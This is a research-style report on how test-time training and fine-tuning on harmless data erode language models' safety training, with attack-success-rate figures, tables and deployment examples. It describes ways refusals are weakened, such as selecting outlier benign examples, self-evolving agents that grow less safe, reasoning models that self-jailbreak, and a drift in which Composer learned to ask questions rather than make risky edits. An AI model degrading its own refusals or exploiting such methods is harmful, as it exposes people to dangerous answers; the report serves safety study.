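# Harmless test-time weight updates and the erosion of safety training

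## What test-time training changes and what safety training leaves behind

Test-time training changes a machine-learning model's weights, its internal numbers, shortly before it answers. Ordinarily, a developer freezes the weights after training and serves the same copy to everyone. With test-time training, the system trains briefly on the incoming query or related material, answers with the altered weights and, in most designs, then discards them. Researchers developed the technique to improve accuracy on unusual inputs. But a chat model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests depends on the same weights, so the extra training might weaken that tendency even when nobody has supplied a harmful example to train on.

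### Weights, loss and gradient steps

A large language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The weights, billions of them in a mid-sized model, determine those probabilities. Developers set the weights by next-token prediction: they take a real text, cut it off at some point, and look up the probability that the model gives to the token that in fact comes next. The loss turns that probability into a penalty:

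loss(θ) = −log p(next token | text so far; θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights. The loss is 0 if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave it 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01.

The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step moves every weight the other way:

θ ← θ − η × gradient

The factor η is the learning rate. To illustrate its effect, consider a toy model with a single weight w that gives the right token a probability of 1/(1 + e^−w). At w = 0, the probability is 50% and the gradient is −0.5. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises w to 0.5 and the probability to 62%, while a step with a rate of 0.1 raises them only to 0.05 and 51%. Real networks use far smaller rates because each step changes billions of weights at once and the gradient gives the slope only at the starting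 point. *Reproducibility Report* (2025), a rerun of an early test-time training method, used 0.00002 for its smallest model and 0.000005 for the larger ones.

Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so developers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For example, a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA trains only two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), which together hold about 131,000 numbers. Their shared dimension, 16, is the adapter's rank. The model then computes with W + sBA, where the scaling factor s sets the strength of the correction. Training so few numbers can still change the model's behaviour substantially, because s and the learning rate can both be large.

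### The operator

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, write test-time training as a single operator:

θ′ = T(θ, D; λ)

T takes the trained weights θ, some adaptation data D and the settings λ, chiefly the learning rate and the number of gradient steps. It produces temporary weights θ′. The system samples its answer using θ′, then normally returns to θ. T is the ordinary training loop, run at test time on very little data.

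Test-time training comes from image recognition. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) rotated each test image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, trained the classifier for ten gradient steps to predict the angle, and then classified the image. The program applies the rotation, so nobody has to label the angle. Accuracy improved mainly on images with noise, blur or other corruption that the training set lacked.

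### Where the adaptation data come from

Labels that need no human annotation are even easier to find in text. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) points out that a prompt is already a set of training examples, because each token is the correct continuation of the tokens before it. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 999 such examples. Gradient steps on them make the prompt more probable under the model. The hope is that they also make the document's vocabulary, subject and style more probable. The loss covers only the prompt, so it carries no information about what a good answer would be or whether the model should answer at all.

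Antonelli and colleagues test this plain version. Ouyang and colleagues consider it too slow for large models. They instead use extra pretraining to prepare a few layers, then compute a correction to those layers with one formula. This method raised the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, by 3.9 points on RULER, which tests retrieving facts from long texts, and by 5.6 points on LongBench-v2, which asks questions about real long documents. This was a base model that had not yet gone through safety training, so these gains are evidence only about usefulness.

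The training data can also come from a large collection of text. Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, indexed 210 million text sequences. For each test text, they found the most similar sequences, its nearest neighbours, and took one gradient step on each neighbour, or several if it was too long to fit in one piece. Starting with the nearest neighbour worked clearly better than ending with it, and the first few steps brought most of the benefit. Training on fifty neighbours cut the models' bits per byte, a rescaled form of the next-token loss, by 20% overall and by more than 60% on program code. The models were small even for 2023, with between 117 million and 1.3 billion weights, and the experiment now matters mostly as the first baseline for language models.

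When a query arrives with worked examples, a program can multiply them. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, did this for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A miniature puzzle shows the procedure. Let digits stand for colours, with 0 for black, and let a slash start a new row. The puzzle has three worked examples:

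- A: 10/00 becomes 01/00
- B: 20/30 becomes 02/03
- C: 00/40 becomes 00/04

The question is what 50/06 becomes, and the hidden rule is to mirror the grid from left to right, so the answer is 05/60. Before attempting this question, the program holds back one worked example at a time and treats it as a practice puzzle with a known answer. It then makes altered copies of these puzzles by rotating or flipping every grid, or by swapping colours.

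| How the program makes the practice puzzle | Examples shown | Question | Known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back C | A and B | 00/40 | 00/04 |
| Hold back B | A and C | 20/30 | 02/03 |
| Hold back A | B and C | 10/00 | 01/00 |
| Hold back A, give every grid a quarter-turn clockwise | B and C, turned | 01/00 | 00/01 |
| Hold back A, exchange colours 1 and 4 everywhere | B and C, recoloured | 40/00 | 04/00 |

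The quarter-turn changes the rule from a left-right mirror to a top-bottom one, but it does so throughout the practice puzzle, so the examples shown still determine the answer. Reordering the examples produces more copies. The program trains a new LoRA adapter on the collection, with the loss on the output grids, and then gives the adapted model the original question. Akyürek and colleagues allowed up to 250 practice puzzles per task and went through them twice in batches of one or two, so a task with all 250 took a few hundred gradient steps. That is much more training than one or two steps on a prompt, though both are called test-time training.

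Test-time training raised an 8-billion-weight model's score on the full public ARC evaluation set from 18.3% to 47.1%, with some help from a vote among the model's answers to transformed copies of each question. In a smaller trial on 80 tasks, a 1-billion-weight model solved 29 with the full method and 13 without augmentation by rotations, flips and colour changes. Gains outside ARC were smaller. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%, though on one of the tasks, evaluating Boolean expressions, it fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

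The remaining source is the model's own answers. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the system samples many answers to a question and rewards those that agree with the majority, so training needs no answer key. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) used TTRL to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, for 250 steps on problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. Its score rose from 24.0% to 37.7%.

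### Why developers want it

The results are more striking when a program can score each attempt. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on one problem at a time for 50 steps, with 512 attempts per step. On a problem from a competition to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics chip, the adapted model's kernel took 2,198 microseconds on an Nvidia A100, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. A run cost about $500. The method set several more records in mathematics, algorithm design and biology.

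The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found 87 papers on updating weights during deployment and describes the field as growing fast. However, changing the weights may not be the best way to get these gains. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) compares test-time training with using a model that has fixed weights and a growing written memory of lessons from earlier attempts. The fixed-weight approach scored better in every setting, across three models and five mathematical tasks, and used about 83 to 85% less computation in one group of runs. At least for discovery problems, developers may have an alternative that leaves the safety-trained weights unchanged.

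### What safety training leaves in the weights

A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given, so if that text is the opening of a bomb recipe, it may well continue the recipe. Safety training later teaches it to decline. Antonelli and colleagues name the usual procedures. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the chat model towards answers that the second model scores highly. In constitutional AI, an AI system does much of the comparing, using a written list of principles. Direct preference optimization omits the preference-predicting model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

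These safety training methods all end in gradient steps on the chat model's own weights. The developer keeps the human comparisons, the scoring model and the list of principles. The finished model retains a conditional pattern of probabilities, in which the opening words of a refusal are very likely after a dangerous request and the opening words of an answer are very likely after a harmless one. A provider may put separate filters around the model, but no part of the model itself is reserved for refusals and protected from change. When T later takes its gradient steps, it starts from weights that encode this pattern, and its loss has no term for refusing unless someone adds one.

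The pattern is also a matter of degree. We write p(x) for the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to the prompt x. In principle, p(x) is the sum of the probabilities of every answer that would break the provider's policy. Nobody can list all those answers, so evaluators estimate p(x) by sampling the model's answers and having another model judge them.

### Counting failures

Antonelli and colleagues gave each model 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and sampled ten answers to each. They used Llama3 70B as the judge and instructed it to call an answer unsafe only if it gave specific harmful content that addressed the request, so an answer that said only "Sure" would count as safe. The judge agreed with human labels on 91% of 300 answers. It was much less accurate when test-time training had made a model repeat itself or echo the request, and it called 50 such outputs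 unsafe although none contained anything harmful. Antonelli and colleagues therefore added a second check, in which a model decides whether each answer is coherent. Refusals pass this check, and incoherent answers are counted as safe.

The procedure produces two measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of all sampled answers that the judge rates as harmful compliance, and ASR@10 is the share of requests for which at least one of the ten answers is harmful. The term "attack" comes from security research, but the request may be a plain question. Neither measure is a direct refusal rate, because irrelevant or garbled replies also count as safe. A model could score zero by refusing everything, so Antonelli and colleagues also tested 100 harmless requests on similar subjects. Before any update, Llama3 8B refused these 30.0% of the time, and Qwen2.5 7B 2.4%.

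An ASR depends on the requests as well as the model. Before any update, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers 0.8% of the time on the AdvBench requests and 57.5% of the time on a set of 48 requests about illicit drugs, explosives and chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Khattar and colleagues, who used a different judge, measured 1% for Llama-3-8B on one collection and 90% on another whose makers had tuned it to get past that model. A low starting ASR therefore does not show that a model refuses reliably, and ASRs from before and after an update can be compared only if the requests, the judge and the sampling stay the same.

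Comparing ASR with ASR@10 shows whether harmful answers are spread across requests or concentrated on a few. If every request had the same 3% chance of drawing a harmful answer, the chance that ten independent samples were all safe would be 0.97^10, or about 0.74, so ASR@10 would be about 26%. If 3% of requests always drew a harmful answer and the rest never did, ASR@10 would be 3%. Antonelli and colleagues measured an ASR of 3.0% and an ASR@10 of 10.0% for Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google, before any update. The 15 harmful answers out of 500 came from 5 of the 50 requests, an average of three in ten samples for each. With an equal chance on every request, about 13 requests would have drawn at least one harmful answer.

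Four of the other six models show the same tendency, though Llama3 8B gave only two harmful answers, which is weak evidence. The remaining two failed too rarely to show any pattern. Qwen3 32B gave one harmful answer in 500 and Qwen3 8B gave none. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Antonelli and colleagues report, and the last column gives the result of the calculation above for each model's ASR.

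| Model before any update | Harmful answers out of 500 | Requests affected out of 50 | Measured ASR@10 | ASR@10 if risk were even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 15 | 5 | 10% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12 | 4 | 8% | 22% |
| Llama3 70B | 9 | 2 | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 1 | 2% | 8% |
| Llama3 8B | 2 | 1 | 2% | 4% |

So after safety training, these models reliably refused all but a few requests, at least on this list. An update can affect the two measures differently. If a model starts giving harmful answers more often to one of those few requests, ASR rises but ASR@10 may not change. If it gives one harmful answer in ten to a request it had always refused, ASR rises by 0.2 points and ASR@10 by 2. With 50 requests, 2 points is also the smallest possible change in ASR@10, and a difference of that size between two runs may come from one unlucky sample.

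## What counts as a harmless update, and when erosion matters

The argument that harmless test-time training can make a chat model less safe has four premises:

1. A test-time update is a small fine-tuning run.
2. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals.
3. The weakening still happens at the dose, and with the kind of data, that test-time training uses. The dose is how far an update moves the weights, which depends mainly on the number of steps, the learning rate and the scaling of the adapter.
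4. Somebody makes a harmful request while the weakened weights are in use.

All four have to hold before anyone receives a harmful answer that the original model would have refused.

When a system takes ordinary gradient steps on the trained weights, a test-time update simply is fine-tuning. Antonelli and colleagues could therefore run some of their experiments through Tinker, a commercial service built for fine-tuning. The comparison is weaker for models with fast weights, a small set of numbers that the network has learned to rewrite as it reads. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes such models with a rule of this form:

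S_t = U(S_{t−1}, x_t; θ)

Each new token changes the fast weights, while the pretrained weights stay fixed. Ouyang and colleagues updated only the fast weights, partly because gradient steps on the prompt would change much of the network. The model still uses the fast weights when it computes a refusal, so changing them could disrupt refusals. But a developer could run safety training while the fast weights are updating, so that the model learns to refuse under those conditions. Results from ordinary fine-tuning are therefore much better evidence about plain gradient steps than about fast weights.

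Ordinary fine-tuning also uses far more data than test-time updates. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) trained Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless instructions with answers. They made three passes over the data, for a total of 5,400 examples. An automatic safety classifier flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests before the training and 17.9% afterwards. The clean-prompt updates of Antonelli and colleagues used one short prompt, at most ten times. A higher learning rate can make up some of the difference, so only experiments with test-time amounts of training can show whether such updates also erode safety training.

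### Harmless content, harmless intent and a clean prompt

An update is harmless if its training data contain no harmful requests or harmful answers, regardless of the purpose of the person who supplied them. A clean prompt is the user's own prompt with nothing added or altered, so it may still be a harmful request.

| What the system trains on | Harmless content | Harmless intent | Clean prompt |
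|---|---|---|---|
| An algebra question, as the user typed it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rotated and recoloured copies of an ARC puzzle | Yes | Yes | No |
| A list of dangerous requests that a moderator wants sorted | No | Yes | Yes |
| A plain request for bomb-making instructions | No | No | Yes |

Someone could also choose harmless content with harmful intent, for its effect on refusals.

The bomb request is the hard case. The update is not harmless, because the training text is harmful, even though nobody has supplied a harmful training example and the system has only followed its usual procedure of training on the prompt. The update makes the model more likely to write that request itself. This is milder than training on bomb recipes, because the loss covers only the prompt.

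Antonelli and colleagues report that clean-prompt updates to LoRA adapters raised the average ASR@10 from 4% to 17% "without any harmful data". They added no harmful data, but the prompts they trained on were the same 50 harmful requests they used to test the models. The rise could come from the harmful wording, or from the gradient steps regardless of wording. An experimenter could tell which by training on harmless prompts of similar length and then asking the harmful questions.

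Clean-prompt updates on harmful requests automatically satisfy the fourth premise, because the request triggers the update and the model then answers that same request with the updated weights.

### What a reset prevents

For every other kind of update, the fourth premise depends on how long the system keeps the new weights. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate design choice from how much data each update uses. A system may train on a single input and keep the new weights for months, or train on a long sequence of actions and discard them at the end. Antonelli and colleagues call a reset after each answer standard practice.

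Suppose that Alice asks a harmless question and Ben, the next user, asks a harmful one. With a reset after every query, the system computes two sets of temporary weights:

θ_Alice = T(θ, D_Alice; λ)

θ_Ben = T(θ, D_Ben; λ)

Both updates start from the original weights θ. Alice's data do not appear in the second line, so Ben's chance of getting a harmful answer is the same as if she had never used the system. Without the reset, the second line would be

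θ_Ben = T(θ_Alice, D_Ben; λ)

and Alice's harmless question could affect Ben's answer.

A strict reset therefore limits the danger to updates made while handling a harmful request. The system might train on the request itself. Or it might train on harmless material, either worked examples that come with the request or passages it retrieves for it. Under a strict reset, a harmless update can cause erosion only in this second case. An update on Alice's question may make her answer worse, but it cannot turn a refusal into compliance, because her question gave the model nothing to refuse.

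Keeping Alice's and Ben's weights apart takes some engineering. Services answer many requests at once from one shared, read-only copy of the weights, which doesn't work if each request updates them. Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *RW-TTT*, warn that naive batching can corrupt a request's temporary weights. Their system tracks which request each set of weights belongs to and applies that request's updates only to that set. With eight streams on one graphics chip, it produced about 275 tokens per second, compared with 30 when the chip handled the streams one at a time and 80 with three separate copies of the model. Without such software, isolating users' updates slows the service, which gives a provider a reason to let users share them.

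### Updates that outlast the query

A rough formula shows how much persistence matters:

extra harmful answers = N × h × Δ

N is the number of answers the system gives before it resets, h is the share of requests that are harmful, and Δ is the rise in ASR. For a harmless question with a strict reset, h is 0, so the product NhΔ is also 0. As an invented example, suppose a shared model gives a million answers before anyone resets it, one request in a thousand is harmful, and erosion has raised the ASR by one percentage point. The model would then give ten extra harmful answers. In practice, Δ would change as updates accumulate.

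**One conversation.** Some designs carry an update through a whole document or conversation. End-to-End Test-Time Training, a method from Stanford University and Nvidia, updates weights in the last quarter of the model's blocks to store text that has passed out of its short attention window. Yu Sun, a co-author, told VentureBeat to think of the model as "an RNN with a huge hidden state". An RNN, or recurrent neural network, carries a running summary of the text it has read. Sun argues the method is about as stable as networks companies already trust. The analogy is reasonable for isolation between documents, since a system can clear the summary before starting the next one, but it is no reason to expect refusals to survive to the end of a long document.

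The risk here is limited to the user's own later requests. A student might paste in chemistry notes for an hour and then ask how to make a nerve agent. If the system took two gradient steps per message, the thirtieth answer would come after 60 steps, and a safety test of the first answer would be weak evidence about the thirtieth. In *Beyond Update Counts*, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026) recommend recording exactly which updates come before each answer that an evaluator scores. They also test whether updates change unrelated behaviour. In one experiment, they selected six settings for teaching a model new facts through LoRA. All six passed the test for learning the facts, but none passed the tests for remembering them later or for leaving unrelated answers unchanged. Refusals are unrelated behaviour for most harmless updates, but the experiment was about facts, and its pass marks can't be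 converted into a fall in refusals.

When many people's prompts train one set of weights, in a shared batch or stream, one person's prompts can affect the answers another person gets. Khattar and colleagues simulated this with TTRL, keeping the updated weights for at least 250 steps. In their main mixed runs, an average batch of eight prompts held three harmful ones and five mathematics problems. Sharing weights can make a model refuse more or less often, and in those runs the models usually came to refuse more.

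**Months of use.** Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep-Time Training*, propose updating a personal agent overnight, while its user is away:

θ_{d+1} = U(θ_d, H_d; B_d)

Each night, the agent trains on the record of that day's interactions within a computing budget, starting from the previous night's weights. A month of harmless office work could therefore affect how it handles a dangerous request on day 31. Other users are safe if the agent's weights are private. Liu and colleagues score the agent by multiplying measures of task completion, efficiency and respect for the user's preferences, so if it stopped refusing dangerous requests, its score on ordinary tasks would not change.

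The best evidence that damage can accumulate comes from agents that train themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had two 7-billion-weight models invent coding tasks and learn from solving them for 200 steps, and tested their safety every ten steps. Safety tended to decline over the run, even though no one was attacking the models. However, one of the two was a base model, which had little safety training to lose. Stronger evidence comes from a version of Llama3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model that had gone through safety training. It also became less safe after training on planning tasks that an AI system had generated. Shao and colleagues note that when an agent produces its own data, developers have less opportunity to add safety examples than in ordinary fine-tuning.

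A safety test at release is of limited use for models whose weights keep changing during use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a model that passed its tests on release day may have changed a month later. It also reports a change that a single overall score would have missed, because only certain kinds of behaviour had shifted. Repeated tests therefore need to measure refusals separately.

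### Who updates weights in late 2026

Updating weights for each query appears to have remained mostly a research technique through 2026, although providers could be doing it without announcing it. In *In-Place Test-Time Training*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the large AI developer ByteDance, describe "train then deploy" as the prevailing approach. In May, Antonelli and colleagues found no dedicated interface for test-time training, so they used Tinker. In November, Liu and colleagues wrote that the weights of personal agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, "typically remain frozen" after deployment. They also cite two systems that do train personal agents from use, OpenClaw-RL and MetaClaw. MetaClaw updates while the user is inactive.

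Cursor, a code editor, is the clearest public example of a service whose weights change continually. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and runs evaluations before release. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the account to March 2026. Cursor had already used a similar loop for Tab, its code-completion model, and needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather data for the next step.

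Composer does not train on a query before answering it, so this is not test-time training. But it meets the fourth premise more fully than any design with a reset, because everyone receives weights changed by other people's harmless work. The updates also unintentionally taught Composer to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. The team noticed the edit rate falling and changed the reward. This drift was towards caution, and Jackson and colleagues do not say whether their evaluations include refusals of harmful requests.

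### Erosion, broken output and general compliance

Erosion is a fall in safety behaviour that a weight update causes, measured on coherent answers. To show that the update caused the fall, an evaluator must give the original and updated models the same text to read, because text alone can weaken refusals. When Shao and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-480B strategies distilled from its earlier programming work, without changing its weights, its refusal rate on requests for dangerous code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. So an agent with frozen weights and a written memory is not automatically safer than one that trains, and a long conversation could lower refusals without any gradient step.

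Broken answers can make the ASR misleadingly high or low. If the safety judge mistakes them for harmful ones, the ASR comes out too high, and the error grows with the share of answers that the update breaks. The coherence check prevents this error by counting broken answers as safe, but a model can then get a low ASR just by producing broken answers. A low ASR after a heavy update is evidence of surviving refusals only if most answers are still coherent.

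Coherent answers can mislead a judge too. Nikkumbh and colleagues asked three native Korean speakers from outside their team to read answers from before and after fine-tuning without knowing which were which. All three found more harmful answers after fine-tuning, but the increase they found was only about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier's. One of the authors had earlier read other samples in the same way and found no increase. The share of Korean answers to harmless prompts that the classifier flagged also rose by 5.5 percentage points after fine-tuning, so the classifier was probably reacting partly to a change of style. Some erosion remains after these corrections, but much less than in the raw figures.

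The same experiment gives some evidence that the damage is more than the general effect of disturbing the weights. The trained changes raised the rate of flagged Korean answers by 14.1 percentage points, while random changes of the same size in every part of the network produced no detectable rise. In English, however, refusals of harmful requests fell by 5.3 points with no detectable change in flagged answers, so a model can refuse less often without giving more dangerous answers.

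An update may also make a model more compliant with requests of every kind. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones that sound similar, and after an update it refuses 93% and 10%. The odds of refusal have fallen by a factor of almost four in both cases, so the model still distinguishes the two kinds of request about as well as before but has a higher threshold for refusing. If the refusal rate on harmless requests had stayed at 30%, the model would have become worse at telling them apart. Khattar and colleagues found that ASR rose after they added harmless instruction-following prompts to TTRL, and they favour the explanation that rewards for following instructions made the models more compliant in general.

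Both patterns count as erosion, because people get harmful answers that they would not have got before. In the first pattern, the update also removes unnecessary refusals. Users may welcome that change, and a developer might mistake the update for a pure improvement. To tell the patterns apart, evaluators need the refusal rate on harmless requests before and after the update, as well as the ASR.

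## Evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals

The claim that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The team fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on datasets that developers commonly used to teach models to follow instructions. Alpaca has about 52,000 everyday instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly, which is smaller. Each fine-tuning run made one pass over a dataset. For Llama, the team used the officially recommended batch size and learning rate, and one pass over Alpaca took about 400 gradient steps.

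They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit in their usage policies. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, so it is an ASR with a strict threshold.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
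| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset came with its own system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message. The team used the same system prompt before and after training, so the rises did not come from a change of prompt. The harmless data did only partial damage. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, the rate was higher, at 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama.

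In both models and with every harmless dataset, refusals weakened more for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for requests in other categories. Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training may have covered these categories less thoroughly, or that the pattern comes from the pretraining text. Either way, a test that leaves out these categories will underestimate the erosion.

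### The choice of harmless examples

Some harmless examples weaken refusals much more than others. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for five epochs on 100 examples from Alpaca. The model complied with 13.0% of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench after training on random examples, and with 71.0% after training on examples selected as likely to weaken refusals. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%. With examples from Dolly instead of Alpaca, the best selection gave 53.3%, compared with 8.2% for random examples.

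The selected examples included unusually many lists, bullet points and mathematics questions. Random mathematics data also did more damage than random examples from general instruction datasets. All these figures are averages over five runs, which varied widely. For random Alpaca examples, the mean was 13.0% and the standard deviation was 8.6 percentage points.

A few harmful examples hidden in the data are unlikely to explain such results. He and colleagues used keywords to remove entries with malicious prompts or openly harmful content. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) later ran an automatic safety classifier over a cleaned version of Alpaca. It flagged 0.6% of the examples, so a random sample of 100 would contain fewer than one flagged example on average.

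Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found a similar contrast between random examples and outliers, which are examples atypical of their dataset. They trained the same Llama model on sets of 100 examples. Its average harmfulness score on the 330 requests from the 2023 experiment was 1.18 before training. Training on outliers raised the score to 3.47 with Alpaca and 3.71 with Dolly, close to the 3.55 that openly harmful examples produced. Random examples produced no detectable change, with scores of 1.13 for Alpaca and 1.21 for Dolly.

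Fine-tuning on examples with answers of fewer than four tokens also sharply weakened refusals. The model then gave very short answers, so its harmful replies contained little practical detail.

Both teams were looking for the worst case, so their results show how much damage 100 harmless examples can do when chosen for that purpose. Only the random samples indicate what happens without such selection. On Llama-2, they produced a rise of between 0 and 13 points.

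### Results on newer models

Newer models were more fragile in some experiments. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples, and its ASR rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. They used the same batch size, learning rate and number of passes as He and colleagues, for a total of 25 gradient steps. But the harmful requests and the judge were different, and He and colleagues counted only answers with the highest score, so the gap between their 13% and the 75% for Llama-3.1 is not entirely due to the models.

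Selection still mattered in these experiments, but less. Even with the 100 examples that He's ranking put last, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 52.7%.

This update was heavy enough to lower Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, a loss that most developers would notice. But refusals can fail without such a large loss of general ability. Qwen's MMLU score fell by less than five points, while its ASR rose almost as much as Llama's. With LoRA and the same number of examples, Llama's ASR was 2.4%, below its starting value, and its MMLU score barely changed. But with 5,000 examples, LoRA produced an ASR of 44.8%.

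The broadest evidence comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models with between 8 billion and 32 billion weights, using LoRA for 200 steps on 1,600 examples, and repeated every run with three random seeds. Three of the datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (programming requests), teach a model to follow instructions. The other two, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions), each teach a narrow task. Two judge models from different families labelled each answer as a refusal, a deflection, compliance or incoherent text, so incoherent answers did not count as harmful. For the seven main models, the judges agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of the LoRA cases.

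The table gives the percentage of 288 harmful requests that each model complied with, as a range over the three runs. It omits Dolly, whose effects were similar to Alpaca's.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.4–59.0 | 35.8–42.7 | 0.3 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 24.7–26.4 | 23.3–33.7 | 2.8–3.5 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 63.5–67.7 | 77.4–91.7 | 21.9–25.0 | 22.6–28.1 |
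| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 18.1–23.6 | 13.9–15.3 | 4.5–5.9 | 1.7–4.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 19.4–29.2 | 6.9–11.8 | 24.3–35.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 16.3–24.0 | 10.1–35.8 | 0.7–1.7 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 | 16.7–21.9 | 18.1–20.5 | 1.0–2.1 | 0.3–2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 13.9–16.7 | 0.3–1.0 | 0.3–0.7 |

Fine-tuning on general instructions weakened refusals in every model, but fine-tuning on narrow tasks almost never did. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, which in all three runs lost more refusals after training on school mathematics (GSM8K) than after training on programming requests. Nothing about GSM8K itself predicts this, so a developer cannot assume that a narrow dataset is safe for a model without testing it on that model.

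Chance also plays a large part. Runs that differed only in the random seed ended a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart, so a small rise or fall in a single run means little. In the first-seed runs where compliance ended at least 10 points higher, the damage came early, with a median rise of 9 points after 25 steps (200 examples).

Other work on narrow tasks is less reassuring. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K nearly quadrupled the attack success rate of conventionally pretrained models, though from a low starting level. It barely changed the rate for models whose earliest training included safety material. *DataRx* (2026) argues that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk from narrow tasks because they used low learning rates and models with unusually strong safety training. In its experiments, the higher learning rate usually gave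 better task accuracy, which gives developers a reason to choose it.

In some experiments, even training on general instructions does almost no damage. As a baseline for other tests, Wang and colleagues trained three recent models on 1,000 examples of cleaned Alpaca. After 300 steps, the models' average harmfulness scores on AdvBench were 1.00, 1.04 and 1.13 on a scale that starts at 1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest average, which means that at most 13% of its answers scored 2 or more. When Cao and colleagues trained the same model for fewer steps on the original Alpaca, it complied with 34% to 59% of requests, most of them from AdvBench.

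The two teams used different versions of Alpaca and different judges, but training settings may matter more. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that the loss of refusals is often caused by poor optimization choices rather than an unavoidable trade-off between usefulness and safety. If they are right, harmless fine-tuning does not have to weaken refusals.

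### Reasoning training

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers often make them by training an ordinary chat model further on mathematics, science or programming problems, which can weaken refusals much more than training on Alpaca does. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights on 313 harmful requests. The models had been trained on written solutions, through reinforcement learning, or both. Their ASRs ranged from 60% to 95%, compared with below 5% for the chat models they were made from.

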